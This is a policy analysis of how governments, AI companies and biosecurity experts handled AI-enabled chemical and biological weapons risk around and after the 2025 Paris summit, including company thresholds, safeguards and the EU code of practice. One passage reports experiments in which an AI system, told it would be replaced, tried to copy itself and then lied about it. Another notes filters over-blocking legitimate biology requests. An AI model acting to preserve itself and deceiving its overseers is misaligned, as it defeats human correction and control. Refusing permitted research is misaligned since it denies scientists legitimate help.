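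In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also covers risks from AI. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some research was too risky to pursue and that institutions would be accountable for reporting on the rest. Meanwhile, the administration is promoting AI in research through its Genesis Mission, which it launched in November 2025.

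The delays are the best evidence against taking the documents at face value. Trump had given OSTP 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise the policy on dangerous research. Reason reported that month that the office had missed the deadline and had not answered questions about it. The policy appeared in July 2026, about ten months late, and the replacement for the screening framework took even longer. An administration that considered biological weapons an urgent danger would hardly have left laboratories and suppliers unsure of the rules for 18 months.

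Still, OSTP finished the screening policy, and it was stronger than Biden's. An administration that had lost interest could have revoked the old framework without replacing it. Hopkins attributes the policy's survival to bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support and several biosecurity incidents, none of which depended on the Paris summit.

On biological weapons, at least, the administration therefore changed the label more than its level of concern. The government's capacity to act on that concern is the weaker point. NIST houses CAISI and must also make the screening policy work, but the administration reportedly planned to dismiss up to 500 people there in February 2025. If Congress does not fund the new duties, the government will have too few people to verify that anyone follows its strict rules.

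Chemical weapons have received less attention than biological ones. CAISI's remit includes them, but DNA screening does not stop anyone from making a nerve agent, and Trump's proposal at the UN concerned only the biological weapons treaty. Since Paris, the main federal commitment specific to AI and chemical misuse has been testing that developers can decline.

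## The company safety frameworks due in Paris

Government testing of AI models is voluntary in both Britain and the United States, so a great deal depends on what developers promise to do themselves. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Most of them did, and nearly all of their frameworks covered biological weapons, but the French organisers held no session to discuss these documents.

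### Who published and who did not

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed this kind of framework in 2023 and has tracked them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records that by December 2025 the other eight signatories had published either nothing or something less than a full framework.

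| Company | First framework | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Complete rewrite in February 2026; version 3.4 in force since July 2026 |
| OpenAI | By August 2024 | Second version by December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | By August 2024 | Version 3.0 by December 2025 |
| Meta | Early February 2025 | Second version, under a new name, by June 2026 |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Shortly before the summit | Still on METR's list in December 2025 |
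| xAI | Draft in February 2025 | Final version dated August 2025 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Still on METR's list in December 2025 |
| G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia | By March 2025 | Still on METR's list in December 2025 |
| IBM | Only a summary of its existing practices | No framework by December 2025 |
| Samsung | Only a framework for AI on its devices | No wider framework by December 2025 |
| Mistral AI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | None by June 2026 |
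| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None | None by December 2025 |

Several companies published at the last moment. On 12 February the newsletter *Weekly Roundup (February 12, 2025)* (2025) reported that Meta and xAI had released their frameworks "in the past few days", and Wildeford also credited Amazon and Microsoft with new commitments in the run-up to the summit. METR had all twelve companies' documents in March, so any that missed the 10 February deadline did so by a few weeks at most. The clearest late case is xAI, which had only a draft ready and finished it in August.

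The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test. Nine days after the deadline, it found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). This finding is compatible with METR's count, because the companies had promised thresholds as well as a document, and some frameworks contain no thresholds.

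By December 2025, Inflection AI had still not published the safety framework that Reid Hoffman had looked forward to discussing in France.

### What the frameworks cover

Help with biological weapons is one of the three dangers METR found most often in the frameworks, along with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Eleven of the twelve companies name it in some form. Seven cover all CBRN weapons, and Meta covers chemical and biological ones. Naver, a South Korean company, gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of misuse, while G42 and Magic mention only biological weapons. The exception is Cohere, which sells AI to businesses and wrote mainly about risks to those customers, such as malware and insecure code.

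Some readers even thought the companies paid too much attention to chemical and biological weapons. *Weekly Roundup* complained that Meta was "still only choosing to evaluate CBRN and cybersecurity risks", which it considered a small part of the harm AI could do. The French organisers had widened their agenda for a similar reason, but had dropped the weapons from it altogether.

A company can name a danger without committing to much. Nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, contain capability thresholds. METR also looked for the most demanding of the Seoul commitments, the promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate. It found conditions for halting deployment in eight frameworks and for halting development in seven.

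### How a biological threshold triggers safeguards

For each threshold, a company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and promises stronger safeguards if the tests find it. The companies differ in whom they expect to misuse the model, what they compare the model's help with, and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold.

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version in force during the summit, the main weapons threshold was a model's ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying a CBRN weapon. Anthropic judged this by comparing what such people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed they had money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

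A model that crosses this threshold needs what Anthropic calls ASL-3 safeguards (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). One half of them protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft, because a thief could run a stolen model without any restrictions. The other half makes misuse harder. Anthropic (2026) has kept its October 2024 plans for this half on its policy page, and they contain four layers:

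- checks on customers who want looser restrictions, for example for safety testing
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that read each question and answer as it appears and can block it
- slower monitoring of conversations afterwards
- a procedure for finding and repairing new jailbreaks quickly.

Meta's framework starts with catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could lead to them. Its three chemical and biological outcomes range from people with little skill using known weapons to well-resourced groups developing new ones. Meta rates a model by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario. If a model reaches the highest level and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company promises to stop developing it.

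*Weekly Roundup* said this method gave Meta more concrete and defensible thresholds. But the highest level applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Read literally, that would not cover a model that gives the same dangerous help as a competitor's, so each company could cite the other's model as a reason not to apply the highest level to its own.

G42, an Emirati AI company, set a simpler threshold. It promised "substantially enhanced safeguards" for a model that could let someone with only introductory biology develop a biological weapon, or that could help design a much more harmful one. G42 also wrote that it needed new measures for specialised biological design tools, although there was less research on how to test them. Hopkins later asked the US government's testing centre to examine the same kind of tool.

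The French AI commission had asked whether a chatbot gave more help than an online search. These companies ask the same question, but several of them compare their models with the tools available at a fixed date, which is 2021 in OpenAI's current framework. Without a fixed date, each new model might add only a little to the one before it, and a company could conclude every time that nothing important had changed.

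Microsoft's framework has four levels, and the lowest includes models that give only already public information. The French commission had judged the models of early 2024 to be at roughly that level. A company could therefore accept the commission's finding and still publish a threshold, since thresholds are meant to prepare for later models.

This leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Phrases such as "significantly assist" have no number attached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), which assessed the same twelve companies, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide or to determine afterwards whether it had complied.

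### Presentations in hotels

Companies could officially present their frameworks to governments and one another at Bletchley Park and Seoul, but not in the main programme in Paris. In a commentary for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh described presentations on company frameworks and emerging security threats that participants had "hastily organised" in hotels around the city. Campos and Touzet wrote in another RUSI commentary that the programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies that had promised frameworks.

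This is hard to reconcile with Bouverot's plan to take stock of existing commitments so that the public would not have to trust the companies.

Outside groups did much of the comparing instead. METR published its comparison within weeks, and the Midas Project kept a public tracker that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) later cited. A thorough comparison could have helped the companies improve their frameworks greatly by copying one another. By the December 2025 assessment's scoring, a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of the twelve would reach 54%, three times the median.

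Public pressure was harder to replace. Wildeford argued that governments should use voluntary commitments to tell companies what outcomes they want, and then press the companies to do more. METR can describe a weak framework but has no influence over a company's licences, contracts or reputation with ministers. A minister who publicly asked a chief executive why a threshold was missing might have had more effect.

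The loss of agreed thresholds was probably the most serious. Experts discussed the subject at side events in Paris, including one at the OECD, but each company kept setting its own thresholds. In late 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, still found biological evaluations hard to compare because companies used different methods, baselines and reporting formats. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* therefore calls for more comparable assessments. A single session in February 2025 could not have solved this, but it might have continued the work that ministers had begun in Seoul.

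Some of the information sharing moved into private channels. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members would share information on threats and worrying capabilities, including CBRN ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared information, but did not report which companies had shared what. This sharing may help the companies protect their models, but it does not help the governments in Paris that had no testing institute.

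Companies still published their frameworks, although the summit paid little attention to them. Wildeford thought this showed that the summits had been good at getting promises from companies, and pointed out that every top company investing billions in AI now had a framework. The date set in Seoul seems to have worked as a deadline even though the host did not check the results.

### Mistral's absence

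Mistral had signed the commitments in Seoul but published no safety framework. Wildeford called this a "notable absence", but was more worried that nobody seemed to care. He saw this as the weakness of all voluntary commitments, which depend on somebody shaming the companies that break them. The French government was in the best position to do that, but it was also promoting Mistral.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Mistral had still not published a framework, and ranked it last of nine companies. Mistral objected to the ranking in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), arguing that the method penalised open models, whose users "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires". It also warned against letting "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

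Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades therefore deserve some caution, but whether a company has published a framework is a matter of fact.

Mistral has a point about filters, since a company can run classifiers on its own servers but not on a model that customers have downloaded. However, that makes testing before release more important, and a malicious user is unlikely to add safety controls. Meta, which had also released models openly, did publish thresholds.

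Scepticism about the risk is a more likely explanation. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a 2024 interview that the debate about existential risk, including the claim that language models can produce biological weapons, had "little scientific evidence". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mensch described the American debate about AI safety as a cover for his rivals' "negligence".

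Mistral has kept some safety promises and made new ones. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks for measurable risk tiers, so it may have unpublished thresholds. On 6 October 2026 Mistral announced its most capable model so far, Mistral Large 4, and said it was testing the model with cyber security leaders, vetted partners and state authorities before releasing the weights. It made the model available for download by 29 October (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026). The following month it signed another voluntary pledge, Macron's Paris Call (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

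The tests Mistral described for the new model concerned cyber security, where the model is among the strongest in the world. Outsiders would learn from a framework whether the company also tests for biological abilities and what it would do if it found them.

### The first stronger safeguards

The best test of a framework is whether it makes a company do something expensive that it might otherwise have put off. Two good examples involving biological weapons came in the months after the summit.

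Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, although it had not shown that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. Its framework has a "High" threshold for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and it requires robust safeguards before such models are released. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In February, around the time of the Paris summit, OpenAI had judged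 versions of another product, deep research, to be "on the cusp" of such help before it added safeguards.

Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop better classifiers and that some competitors have since built similar ones. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own policy, but AISI's jailbreak tests also suggested that safeguards against biological misuse had become stronger.

The Paris summit deserves little credit for either decision. Both companies had frameworks before the Seoul deadline, and Anthropic's is older than the Bletchley Park summit. The summits had more influence on companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which published theirs as the deadline approached. There is less evidence about those companies. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised Meta's analysis of threats but judged its work on chemical and biological risks inadequate.

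### What companies have changed since

The frameworks have changed many times, usually tightening in some places and loosening in others. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May, the month it activated its ASL-3 standard, it relaxed the standard's security requirements by changing a footnote. The standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or against employees under pressure from a state. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated employees under such pressure.

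OpenAI narrowed the list of risks it tracked between March and December 2025. In March, METR recorded that the list included persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By December, according to METR, OpenAI still listed biological and chemical threats but had dropped persuasion and radiological and nuclear threats. Over the same period, xAI added conditions for halting deployment, and Nvidia added conditions for halting development.

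The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if others do not, and whether it would consider pausing now depends partly on what its competitors do.

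Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Evidence about whether a model had crossed a threshold was too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Biology was its main example. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.
- The political climate had turned against regulation and towards competition and growth.
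- The safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company. A RAND study had found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

It also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now saw no value in any company's safety promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defended the change, writing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

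The defence is accurate about the wording, but accepting it means accepting much of the criticism. A company can pause without any policy. The old commitment was valuable because it let governments and competitors know in advance what Anthropic would do under commercial pressure, and Anthropic removed it when that pressure rose.

Anthropic also responded differently to ambiguous evidence in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, when it could not tell whether a model was dangerous, it added filters, which was a manageable step. In 2026, it cited the same uncertainty as a reason why it could not bind itself to stop. Agreed thresholds would not have removed the scientific difficulty, but they could have settled in advance who has to act when the tests are unclear. No government has used the summits to settle this.

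The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. In March 2025 METR had counted these three and Anthropic among the seven companies with conditions for halting development. The reviewers also found that no company had run a trial with human participants to measure uplift from the flagship models the institute assessed, although Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model in February 2025. Companies are therefore making decisions about more capable models without the kind of evidence most relevant to their own thresholds.

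The new Anthropic policy did bring more disclosure. It requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic admitted that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic also downgraded its verdict from February. The old thresholds would not have required the company to disclose the gap.

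Filters can also block legitimate biologists, who ask many of the questions that an attacker would ask. In August 2026, after too many false alarms, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests. The company still barred work with obvious dangerous uses, including in virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A month later, it announced stronger restrictions on such research in its latest models (Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*).

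Alongside that announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This cautious wording does not establish that anyone intended to build a weapon. But the thresholds that led to the stronger safeguards of 2025 were mainly about novices, and people with scientific training need less help and can more easily pass off a dangerous request as ordinary research. In May 2026, Anthropic had revised its separate threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, the one most relevant to experts, to "better track the threat model of concern".

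## Biological risk at the side events

Company staff met away from the main hall in Paris, and so did biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease. The French organisers officially recognised at least one of the specialists' meetings.

### What official recognition meant

According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, more than 100 events were due to take place around the summit on 11 February. The ministry singled out those on democracy and the environment. Hosts who wanted official recognition had to apply to the summit team and accept the AI Action Summit charter, which required events to relate to the five themes, be free to attend and take place on 11 February. Hosts could use the summit logo but received no money or other help from the French government. They also agreed to promote the summit and its objectives and to submit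 a paper on their results, but the charter did not oblige any government to respond.

A side event can bring together people who rarely meet and let them speak more freely than they could in a negotiation, but the participants have no authority to commit their governments to anything. The French timetable was a further disadvantage, since official side events had to compete with the leaders' session on the same day.

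The French summit team's recognition of an event about biological misuse is still some evidence that it did not consider the subject out of place under the five themes. The team left others to organise and pay for the discussion. It had many applications to review, though, so it may not have thought about this one for long.

### The NTI and RAND workshop

That event was "AI Safety Institutes and AIxBio Governance", a workshop for about 25 people that NTI and RAND held on 11 February. "AIxBio" is specialists' shorthand for the combination of AI and the life sciences. The workshop was about how to prevent biological misuse, a risk that the French AI commission had played down by citing RAND's 2024 study.

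NTI lists three goals for the workshop:

- a shared framework for understanding which thresholds in AI development would present unacceptable biological risks
- a research agenda for technical guardrails against misuse
- ways for AI safety institutes to work together and share resources.

The participants were policymakers and experts from safety institutes, AI developers and the biosecurity community. Jaime Yassif of NTI and Sella Nevo, director of RAND's Meselson Center, chaired the meeting. The hosts sent out questionnaires beforehand and held one session on each goal.

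*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the workshop's participants came from "advanced industrial economies". The workshop therefore did little for countries without a testing institute.

On the first goal, participants told the hosts that technical experts needed to agree on "red lines", meaning AI capabilities that would pose unacceptable biological risks. They also saw a need to win policymakers' support for these definitions.

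In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define a red line as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, but note that the term has no universally accepted definition. Most thresholds in company frameworks are less strict, because a developer can cross them if it adds safeguards.

RAND's account of the workshop, *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, instead emphasizes participants' strong support for "if-then" frameworks, in which a measurable result triggers a response chosen in advance. Participants preferred specific indicators to broad scenarios because they wanted to act in time even when nobody could fully quantify the risk. Several companies' frameworks already worked roughly this way.

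The two ideas are compatible, since stopping development is one possible response in an if-then framework. But a shared red line requires governments to agree on more, including which ability is unacceptable and how to tell that a model has it. Two governments could adopt the same if-then framework and choose different responses.

The experts from safety institutes also wanted a comprehensive research agenda on guardrails, and thought specialists outside government could help them write it. Participants suggested expanding the international network of institutes and involving the institutes in the AIxBio Global Forum, an expert group that NTI founded in 2024.

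The workshop produced eight proposals, including international standards, safe testing environments, and contact points at bodies such as the World Health Organization. Another was to form flexible "coalitions of the willing", which suggests that some participants expected little from agreements among all the countries at the summit. RAND's summary of the proposals names no government responsible for carrying them out and gives no budget or deadline.

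The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and the think tank Pour Demain hosted a second event on biological risk, a meeting on safety and security in the life sciences, according to an account by the biosecurity organisation IBBIS that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins moderated a panel on preventing pandemic-level harm, with speakers from the EU AI Office and the Frontier Model Forum. IBBIS used the occasion to point out that countries had no common standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

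### Thresholds at Palaiseau

AISI and the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, held a two-hour session on thresholds on 7 February, four days before the NTI and RAND workshop. They held it at the Institut Polytechnique in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes the session as an official side event, so the French organisers must have made exceptions to their rule about the date.

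This session had a clearer link to the official preparations. Agnes Delaborde, who chaired the safety working group under the summit's Trust in AI theme, gave one of the introductions. The hosts also mentioned the Seoul ministers' ambition to identify thresholds, which the leaders left out of their statement.

The first panel considered whether thresholds were useful. Véronique Rouyer of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and Peng Wei, an aerospace engineer, had experience in industries that have long used safety limits. The other speakers came from the EU AI Office, the Frontier Model Forum and SaferAI, a research group.

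The second panel was about setting thresholds in practice. Its speakers were Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Maeve Ryan of Meta, AISI's then chief technical officer Jade Leung, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems. The agenda did not single out biological weapons, but Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI all dealt with them in their own work.

Karine Perset of the OECD presented the results of the survey that Schuett and his colleagues later published. They had invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and thought a company should disclose when its model exceeded one. They also worried that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or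 not, and so stay below a threshold.

Respondents agreed much less on the details. They were divided on how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, so their questions may have made thresholds seem desirable. The ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals by February 2025, but the experts were not close to agreeing on any numbers.

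### Other meetings that week

The Paris AI Security Forum met on the weekend before the summit and seems to have been independent of it. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* lists 16 talks, including one about biological AI models and one about nuclear weapons. Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins spoke about the difficulty of governing specialised biological models, and later urged the US government to test them. Philip Reiner's talk was called "AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems", which suggests that it was about the arsenals of states rather than private groups using AI to build a weapon. Most of the other talks were about cyber security, protecting AI models or keeping them under control.

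On the morning of 11 February, CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, and Sorbonne University held an official side event on the role of AI safety institutes. The university's announcement, *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks*, lists expected speakers from the British institute and, subject to change, from France's INESIA and the EU AI Office. These bodies are the best placed to test models for biological abilities, but the announcement does not mention biology.

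A round table that afternoon also addressed misuse, but its hosts chose to focus on cyberattacks. They explained in the Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum’s Guide to the AI Action Summit* (2025) that cyber security was one of the most studied areas of AI misuse, and noted that international cooperation on severe risks was still "in its embryonic stage". The summit organisers also emphasised cyber security.

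Ministers attended some events outside the main programme. In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (2025), John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, describes a dinner on governing AI organised by the Tony Blair Institute. He writes that he had never seen so many current and former ministers together. Peter Kyle spoke there about investment in Britain and the importance of safety. McDermid also joined a panel in the Grand Palais on trust, governance and "industry commitments". This was probably the closest the main programme came to discussing the Seoul promises, but by his account the panel reached no firm conclusions.

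None of these meetings was devoted to chemical weapons. Most of the specialists who came to discuss weapons risk were from the life sciences, and their proposals dealt with pathogens and DNA.

### The scientific report and the back room

Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report* at least twice that week, first at the science conference in Palaiseau. McDermid, who had contributed to the report, remembered that Bengio was most concerned about the pace of change. The discussion that followed covered the agency of AI systems, the power of a few companies and cyber security.

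Bengio gave his second presentation on 11 February at an event that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique held with Microsoft and other partners. According to Renaissance Numérique's *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (2025), he described experiments in which an AI system read that a new version would replace it, tried to copy itself elsewhere and then lied about it. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft compared AI with genome editing, but her point was about how governments test such dual-use technologies, not about weapons. Neither this account nor McDermid's mentions any discussion of biological attacks.

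In the report itself, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that recent AI systems could give some instructions and troubleshooting advice for reproducing known chemical and biological weapons, and could help design new toxic compounds. They added that a real attempt would still require substantial resources and expertise, and that a full assessment was difficult because much of the relevant research is classified.

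Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris, wrote in a commentary for RUSI that the organisers had "relegated" discussion of the report to a back room. Transformer, whose writer was also there, reported that it was "quite literally pushed into a back room" while company executives took centre stage. An account on the United Nations platform AI for Good is more sympathetic to the French, but it also describes the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that wanted "tools not rules". It mentions that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain objected that the report was too long to read.

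The French government had been more enthusiastic in January. When the UK government published the report, Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, praised it and called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust". She and Kyle promised to continue the discussion at the summit. France kept that promise only in a narrow sense, since people could discuss the report during the week but it had little place in the leaders' programme.

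Britain continued to provide the project's secretariat while governments looked for a permanent home for it, and Bengio's group published a second edition on 3 February 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026).

### The search for red lines since Paris

Workshop participants had named NTI's AIxBio Global Forum as a venue for further work, so it is the best place to look for the workshop's results. NTI held the Forum's first meeting online in April 2024, ten months before the Paris summit, with more than 25 participants, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. The Forum's work since the summit therefore mostly continues an existing project.

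In July 2025 more than 35 experts, including Bengio, the geneticist George Church and the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025). They warned that AI could help more people cause harm and make the worst attacks more severe. They said that without sufficient guardrails, someone might be able to use AI to design pathogens more dangerous than those in nature "within the next few years". They called on governments, companies and others to develop safeguards, but did not define a red line or a threshold. NTI planned to present the statement in Geneva at its event *A Call to Action*, held during a meeting on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. This gave the experts an audience of treaty officials, but once again they were speaking at a side event and had no vote in the negotiation.

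The Forum has made more progress on practical tools. NTI reported in September 2026 that the Forum's members had proposed rules on who should have access to biological AI models and had published regular reviews of new capabilities. They had also worked on the problem that generative AI can rewrite a harmful protein so that DNA screening software no longer recognises it. A fix developed jointly by several sectors raised the average detection rate for such variants to 72%, and to 97% for those most likely to still work. To help close the remaining gap, NTI and the company Lattice Automation built a prototype that attaches a signed record to a DNA sequence, showing how it originated.

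The Forum's newest working group is closer to what the Paris participants had asked for. In the summer of 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, brought together people who test models for biological abilities in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), their first tasks include defining common terms, creating a standard form for reporting results, and listing the terms that still have no shared definition.

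The group has to start there, which shows how far away agreed red lines were in Paris. The same model can score differently on a biology test depending on whether the tester sets its reasoning effort to "high" or "max", and testers do not always report the setting. A high score also does not prove that an attack is more likely, because a would-be attacker may still lack materials or laboratory skills. NTI writes, "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." To define a red line, experts would have to agree on a test, on what its result means for a real attacker, and on how much risk is too much.

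The group plans an exercise that could help with the last two questions. Members will separately decide what a developer should do about the same test result, then examine whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or the acceptable level of risk. But participation is voluntary and NTI does not publish the membership. Members may discuss only public information and will not test particular models or make decisions about their release. These limits probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to attend the same meetings, but they prevent the group from enforcing anything it agrees on.

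This work has not produced a set of biological red lines so far. NTI does not credit the Paris workshop with the new group, although the subject is much the same. Before the next summit, in February 2026, Greg Butchello of NTI was still complaining that AI and biology were not getting the attention they needed. In October, Raj Panjabi argued in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards were not enough. He called for "clear triggers for action before a crisis", which is close to the if-then approach that experts had recommended in Paris 20 months earlier.

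## Binding rules in the European Union and US states

Panjabi considers voluntary safeguards insufficient. When the summit opened in February 2025, the European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, which applies in France and had been in force for six months. It requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most advanced general-purpose models, roughly the large-scale harms that such models make possible. While leaders met in Paris, a group of independent experts was drafting a code of practice on how to comply with that duty. Yoshua Bengio, whose scientific report received little room at the summit, was one of the group's chairs.

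### How the EU code deals with weapons

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on 10 July 2025 and is voluntary. Companies must still meet the duties in the AI Act, and one that refuses to sign the code must show its compliance another way. The Commission expects this to take more paperwork and give less legal certainty.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It lists four risks that every signatory must examine. CBRN comes first, followed by loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three were on the agenda at Bletchley Park, and the fourth overlaps with information integrity, the one risk leaders named in the Paris statement.

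The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. A model presents this risk if it could help by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", such as a novice using a chatbot, or by making an attack much more harmful, such as by helping a trained scientist create a worse pathogen. The help could come at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company could choose which dangers to cover and how to describe its thresholds. The code requires a signatory to cover all four risks and, for each one, to define its thresholds as measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

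### What a developer has to do

The code sets out a cycle that a company must complete before it releases a model:

1. Write a safety framework that defines the tiers, describes the safeguards for each one and estimates when the company will have a model in the next tier.
2. Work out scenarios in which the model could contribute to a CBRN attack or accident.
3. Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
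4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users get around the safeguards.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.
6. Send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The report must justify the decision to go ahead. It must include all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of questions and answers from each test, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires. It normally updates the report every six months if the model is among its most capable.

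Outside evaluators must take part in the testing. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exceptions, for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator and for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through the process.

The fifth step is stricter than the promises many companies now make in their own frameworks. It applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. As a signatory of the code, it has still agreed not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable, although Anthropic itself decides what is acceptable.

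### Who signed and what the AI Office can enforce

The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Nine of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments have accepted the safety chapter, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign. The Act still binds non-signatories that offer their models in the EU.

IBM and Mistral signed, although neither had published a full safety framework under the Seoul commitments. If their models are advanced enough for the chapter to apply, they must give the AI Office an unredacted framework with tiers for CBRN risk. They have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

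The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. On 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to the market and can fine a company just for refusing to provide information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) again lists CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that companies must address.

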